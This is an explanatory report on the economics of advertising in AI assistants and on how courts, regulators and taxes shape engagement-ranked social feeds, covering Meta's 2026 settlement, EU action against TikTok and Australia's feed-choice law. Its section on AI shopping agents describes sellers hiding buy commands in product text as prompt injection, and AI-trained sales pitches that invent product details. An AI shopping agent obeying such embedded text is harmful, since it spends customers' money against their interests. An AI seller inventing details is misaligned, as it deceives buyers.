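Suppose a subscriber is worth $100, and leaving out an ad raises the chance that a user subscribes by 0.02 percentage points. Leaving it out is then worth 2 cents. If the better, ad-free answer also makes the user likely to stay longer, and that is worth another cent, the owner should show the ad only if it earns more than 3 cents. An ad might earn that much on a question about mattresses, but probably not on one about history homework.

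If an ad annoys the user and makes the answer worth 10 cents less to them, the owner counts that loss only if it affects future revenue.

| What the ad earns | Most profitable choice | Choice that maximises the combined value to owner and user |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 cents | No ad | No ad |
| 3 to 10 cents | Ad | No ad |
| More than 10 cents | Ad | Ad |

(For simplicity, the last column counts only the ad's revenue and the user's loss.) Competition narrows the range in which the two choices differ, because the owner loses more from an annoying ad when users can easily switch to a rival. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but lost users and subscriptions later, and switching to ad-free answers afterwards did not fully make up for those losses.

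This result depends partly on the model's assumptions that ads drive people away and that only ad-free answers build loyalty. Under these assumptions, a useful answer that carries an ad does nothing to keep a user. Pandora's experiment supports the idea that ads reduce use, but the drop was too small to outweigh the extra ads.

### Why fewer ads can mean a worse assistant

Ads can also pay for a better free service. Ji and colleagues model a platform with no competitors that chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each of its plans. The platform can't see how much each person values quality, so if it improves a cheap plan, some people who would have paid for an expensive one may switch to it. This gives the platform a reason to keep the quality of its cheap plans low.

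They measure the value of serving a person who values quality at θ, after allowing for this lost revenue, as

θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ)

where F(θ) is the share of people who value quality less than θ, and f(θ) is the density of people at θ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A platform that relied only on subscriptions would offer those people nothing useful. Advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve some of them.

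Other users may be worse off. When only some plans have ads, the model predicts that the ads will make the middle plans less useful. This leaves subscribers to the ad-free plan with a worse alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same service.

A simpler example shows why limiting ads can help users up to a point. Suppose a free plan has ad intensity a, between 0 and 1, and quality q. The platform earns a × q from ads and spends q²/2 on computing, so its most profitable quality is q = a. The ads spoil part of the answer, so its value to the user is q × (1 − 0.8a).

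| Limit on ad intensity | Quality the platform provides | Value to the user | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ads banned) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1 (no limit) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Without a limit, the platform chooses the maximum number of ads. The best limit for users is 0.625, which gives them a value of about 0.31. A stricter limit reduces ads, but it also reduces the revenue that makes it worthwhile for the platform to pay for quality. Ji and colleagues also find in their fuller model that, under certain conditions, a moderate limit can be better for consumers than either a ban or no limit. They do not estimate that limit for a real assistant. Competition or subscription income could also keep quality up without ads.

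Cheaper computing could ease the conflict. In the same model, lower computing costs let the platform offer better answers with fewer ads. Total ad revenue can still rise because ads alongside better answers are worth more to advertisers.

### Putting the user in the objective

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes the user's interests directly in its objective. The system recommends restaurants in a food court and gives each advertiser a promotion strength from 0, which leaves it out, to 4, which produces pushy sales language. It searches for the combination of strengths that maximises the advertisers' total value plus the user's value.

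The weight on the user's value, w, determines which answer scores highest. The table uses invented values for a case with one advertiser. Each answer's score is the advertiser's value plus w times the user's value.

| Answer | Advertiser's value | User's value | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the advertiser out | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Mentions it among other options | 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 85 |
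| Calls it the best choice by far | 8 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 38 |

The pushy answer wins if w is below 0.6, the neutral mention wins between 0.6 and 5, and the answer without the advertiser wins above 5. Liu and colleagues' objective corresponds to w = 1. Xu and colleagues' auction maximises welfare, which they define as the combined gains of the advertisers and the platform, so it accounts for users' interests only through the rules on labelling and relevance.

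Liu and colleagues set advertisers' payments by the VCG rule, under which each advertiser pays for the loss it causes others, including the user. At w = 1, the advertiser in the example would pay 1, because mentioning it lowers the user's value from 9 to 8. A platform trying to maximise revenue might prefer a different rule.

Their system also has to estimate the user's value, and in the experiments language models made that estimate for five invented types of customer. An evaluator that can't check a claim may give a high score to an attractive falsehood, as El and Zou's simulated buyers did. Raising w would then give the falsehood more influence.

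### Selling to an AI shopper

Shoppers may soon leave the choice of product to an AI agent, a language model that can search shops and place orders. Advertisers will then have a reason to write ads for the agent. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver such ads through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data.

An agent may ignore an attractive photograph, but it reads product descriptions, and a seller can test thousands of wordings to see which ones make it more likely to choose a product. A seller could also hide an instruction in the text, such as a command to buy the product. This is a form of prompt injection. Maier and colleagues note that prompt injection is already on a security project's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. *Ads for Agents* cites research on attacking web agents through ads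 and on whether the wording of a tool's description biases an agent's choice.

Clicks would become a poorer guide to what people want, because an agent might open fifty product pages to compare prices for one customer. A platform that counted those visits as interest could charge advertisers for pages the customer never saw.

El and Zou's results may apply more to this market than to human shoppers, since a language model made every choice. Their trained sellers learned which pitches GPT-4o-mini tended to choose, and some of those pitches contained invented details. Unlike the simulated buyers, a shopping agent could check the seller's claims against the manufacturer's specifications before buying.

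## Who can change the objective, and what have they changed?

Platforms set their own objectives and sometimes change them, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Courts, regulators, lawmakers and users can't edit the ranking code, but they can influence it in four ways. They can press for a different objective, such as one that ignores viewing time. They can add a constraint, like the limit on skewed delivery in the US housing-ads settlement. They can get users a choice of ranking. Or they can use taxes, fines or subscriptions to change how much money platforms make from optimising for engagement.

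### Meta's settlement over teenagers

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, alleging that the design of Facebook and Instagram drove children to use them compulsively and that Meta misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years.

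Users under 18 will get two hours a day across the two apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalisation, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

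The judge approved the settlement within hours, according to TPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies the allegations. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) examines the court documents and reports that the stricter limits apply only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent obligations. About $5 billion of the money also depends on what those companies do. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, but the payments PPC Land found in the documents add up to at most $17.2 billion.

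PPC Land reports that earlier that year, in March, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for unfair practices, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million.

The settlement's terms affect the feed in different ways:

| Term for users under 18 | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Daily limit, night block, muted notifications, regular pauses | None. They limit time spent with the feed |
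| Hidden like counts, option to turn off autoplay | None directly. They change how the app presents posts |
| Existing measures against repeated exposure to sensitive content, such as posts about dieting | A constraint on what the system recommends |
| Option of a non-personalised feed | Date order replaces the ranking score for those who choose it |

Meta can therefore go on ranking most teenagers' feeds by engagement. The privacy group EPIC objects to this in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It would prefer a default, for adults too, that lets platforms personalise feeds using only the preferences users have expressed themselves.

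A time limit can still change what is profitable. Suppose three teenagers would spend 40, 110 and 200 minutes a day on the apps, and a change to the feed would lengthen use by 10%. Without a limit, the change adds 35 minutes in total. With a two-hour limit it adds only 14, because the heaviest user is already at the limit and the second reaches it after 10 more minutes. The limit therefore reduces what Meta gains from making the feed more absorbing for heavy users, but not for light ones. It also gives Meta a new reason to favour videos of at least 22 minutes, which PPC Land says do not count towards the limit.

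### Europe's rules on recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like), and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' mental health.

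Disclosing the main parameters doesn't reveal much unless the platform also discloses their weights. Like X's published weights, the disclosure can also go out of date. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says that the company's models and their inputs "change frequently".

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, first objected to the design of the apps. In February 2026 it reached preliminary findings against TikTok, partly because endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

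On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking. One official called it the first case to deal directly with recommendations based on engagement, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok treats repeated viewing of, for example, weight-loss videos as a sign of interest and recommends more of them, and that viewing time can outweigh a user's click on "not interested". According to the Greek site advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, the Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly.

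If a video's score adds 0.01 for each expected second of viewing and subtracts twice the probability of a "not interested" click, removing viewing time from the score could reverse the order of two videos.

| | Expected viewing | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video | 40 seconds | 5% | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Cookery video | 20 seconds | 1% | 0.18 | −0.02 |

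Viewing time could still shape the feed if TikTok kept using it to decide which versions to launch, so a regulator would have to examine those decisions as well as the ranking code.

All these findings are preliminary. TikTok rejects the latest ones as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and can still contest them. The maximum fine is the same as in the case over Meta's scam ads, but the Commission had not yet fined TikTok under these rules, according to mitk.am.

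### Australia's choice of default

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law that lets users over 16 choose what they see when they open a social media app, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The law takes effect after 12 months. Companies that break it face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater, according to Khaama Press's *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*.

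*My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), which announced the draft law, says that platforms must notify users and offer them either a personalised default feed or one made up of accounts they follow. The law does not make a chronological feed the default, and the announcement doesn't say that the second feed must show the newest posts first, so a platform might be able to rank those posts by engagement. Safety advocates and the Greens had wanted platforms to switch recommendations off unless a user turned them on, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*.

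The Australian government tried to stop platforms from hiding the choice or making it unattractive. Its draft bill required the feed of followed accounts to be as convenient as the recommended one and barred platforms from switching users back without their consent, according to UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, which relays a BBC report. The draft also required platforms to keep asking users whether they want to switch. Platforms in Europe don't have to remind users of their right to switch, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

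Prompts could matter a great deal. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed, according to an EU official quoted by mitk.am. Yet almost half of Australians surveyed said they would be willing to turn recommendations off, although about two-thirds of Generation Z would keep them. Some of the gap may be because the options are hard to find. People may also like the idea of a chronological feed more than using one. TikTok is also a difficult case because many of its users come for videos by people they don't follow.

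An option that few people use does little harm to a platform. Even if the 0.2% who use it halved their time on the app, total use would fall by only about 0.1%, and the platform would have no reason to change everyone else's feed.

### Instructions in users' own words

On 13 October 2026 Meta announced a tool called "Your algorithm", which lets people tell Facebook what they want to see. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that users can list topics, or click "interested" or "not interested" on a post and describe what they liked or disliked. A large language model interprets the text, and the recommendations change within the same session. For example, someone could ask for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos (Kumari, *Tired of AI slop?*, 2026).

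Meta's tool lets people tell the system what they want, but the system also continues to use their behaviour. If someone asks for fewer political arguments but reads every one that appears, what they see next depends on how much weight the system gives to the request and to the reading. In its announcement, Meta didn't disclose those weights or say how many people use the tool.

The evidence on similar controls is not encouraging. During the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of publicly promoting "Take a Break" when very few teenagers used it, according to TPR. The Commission's complaint about TikTok's "not interested" button suggests another problem, which is that people have little reason to keep using a control that doesn't seem to work. Meta could show that its tool is different by publishing how many people give it instructions and how much their feeds have changed a month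 later.

### The problem of changing alone

Meta argues that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another", so the settlement will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures. Meta would benefit from restrictions on its competitors, but the argument has some support. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, people spent more time on other social media.

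Competition affects the choice of objective. In a hypothetical market, two equally large platforms each earn $100 million a year by ranking for engagement. Switching to a calmer feed would cost each of them $5 million if both switched, and much more if only one did.

| | Revenue | After $10 million in legal costs for each engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Both rank by engagement | $100 million each | $90 million each |
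| Both adopt the calmer feed | $95 million each | $95 million each |
| One changes alone | $80 million, and $115 million for its rival | $80 million, and $105 million for its rival |

Without legal costs, the platforms wouldn't want the calmer feed even if they could agree to adopt it. With legal costs of $10 million, both would be better off if they changed together, but each would do better still by keeping its engagement feed while the other changed. So neither changes unless both are forced to, or unless the legal costs exceed $20 million, at which point each is better off changing regardless of what its rival does.

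The settlement partly reflects this problem. Meta faces the tightest limits only if its main rivals face them too, and TPR describes the conditional payment as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm to Meta if they don't. PPC Land also found that if a state later gives one of those rivals easier terms, it must ease Meta's terms to match.

### Taxes and subscriptions

A tax on advertising revenue would make engagement less profitable, but it wouldn't necessarily change the ranking. If a platform earns money only from ads, a 30% tax takes the same share of its income whichever feed it chooses, so the feed that earned most before the tax still earns most after it. The tax can change the platform's choice of feed if it also has non-advertising income that depends on satisfied users. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars.

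| Ranking | Ad revenue | Subscriptions | Total without tax | Total after a 30% ad tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 100 | 10 | 110 | 80 |
| By users' survey answers | 80 | 25 | 105 | 81 |

Any rate above 25% would make the second ranking more profitable in this example. But a platform that made the change would still pay $24 million in tax, leaving it with less to spend on the service. As with limits on ads in chatbots, users of the free version could get a worse product.

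A government could instead charge only platforms that behave in a certain way. Australia passed such a charge in August 2026 (MLex, *News media bargaining incentive passes Australian parliament*, 2026). Large platforms can avoid it by making commercial deals with news outlets, regardless of how they rank posts. A similar charge on engagement ranking would target the objective more directly than a general ad tax, but officials would need to define engagement ranking and inspect platforms' ranking systems.

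Subscriptions weaken the link between how long people use a service and how much it earns, because a subscriber usually pays the same for one hour a day as for five. Some link remains because people who stop using a service tend to cancel. Netflix, which relies heavily on subscriptions, still measures its recommendations by how much people watch. And if a subscription removes only the ads, the platform may rank the subscriber's feed as before.

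Replacing ads entirely would also be expensive for users. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That is about $56 a year for each of its 3.6 billion daily users. If only one in ten paid, Meta would have to charge each of them about $560 a year to earn the same amount. Many people could not afford that, and those who did pay would find fewer of their friends on its platforms.

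### Government influence over speech

Any government that can change a feed can also affect which opinions people see. Australia's conservative opposition made this objection to the draft law, arguing that it would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" (Henderson, Taylor and Canavan, *Coalition opposes Labor’s Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*). The government later removed a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. Khaama Press reports that the US ambassador still warned that vague definitions and large fines could lead platforms to restrict lawful posts.

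The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Letting users choose between two feeds gives officials hardly any control over what either contains. A duty to reduce harmful content gives them more, because a platform that risks a large fine for showing a harmful post but none for hiding a harmless one has a reason to hide both. A ban on using viewing time would apply to every subject equally, but it could still favour some political views over others, since some kinds of post hold people's attention longer.

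The constitutional protection of free speech also limits what US lawmakers can do. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, according to PPC Land's timeline. Meta's settlement didn't depend on that question because the company agreed to the terms. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told TPR that some of the changes would have been hard to get through legislation.
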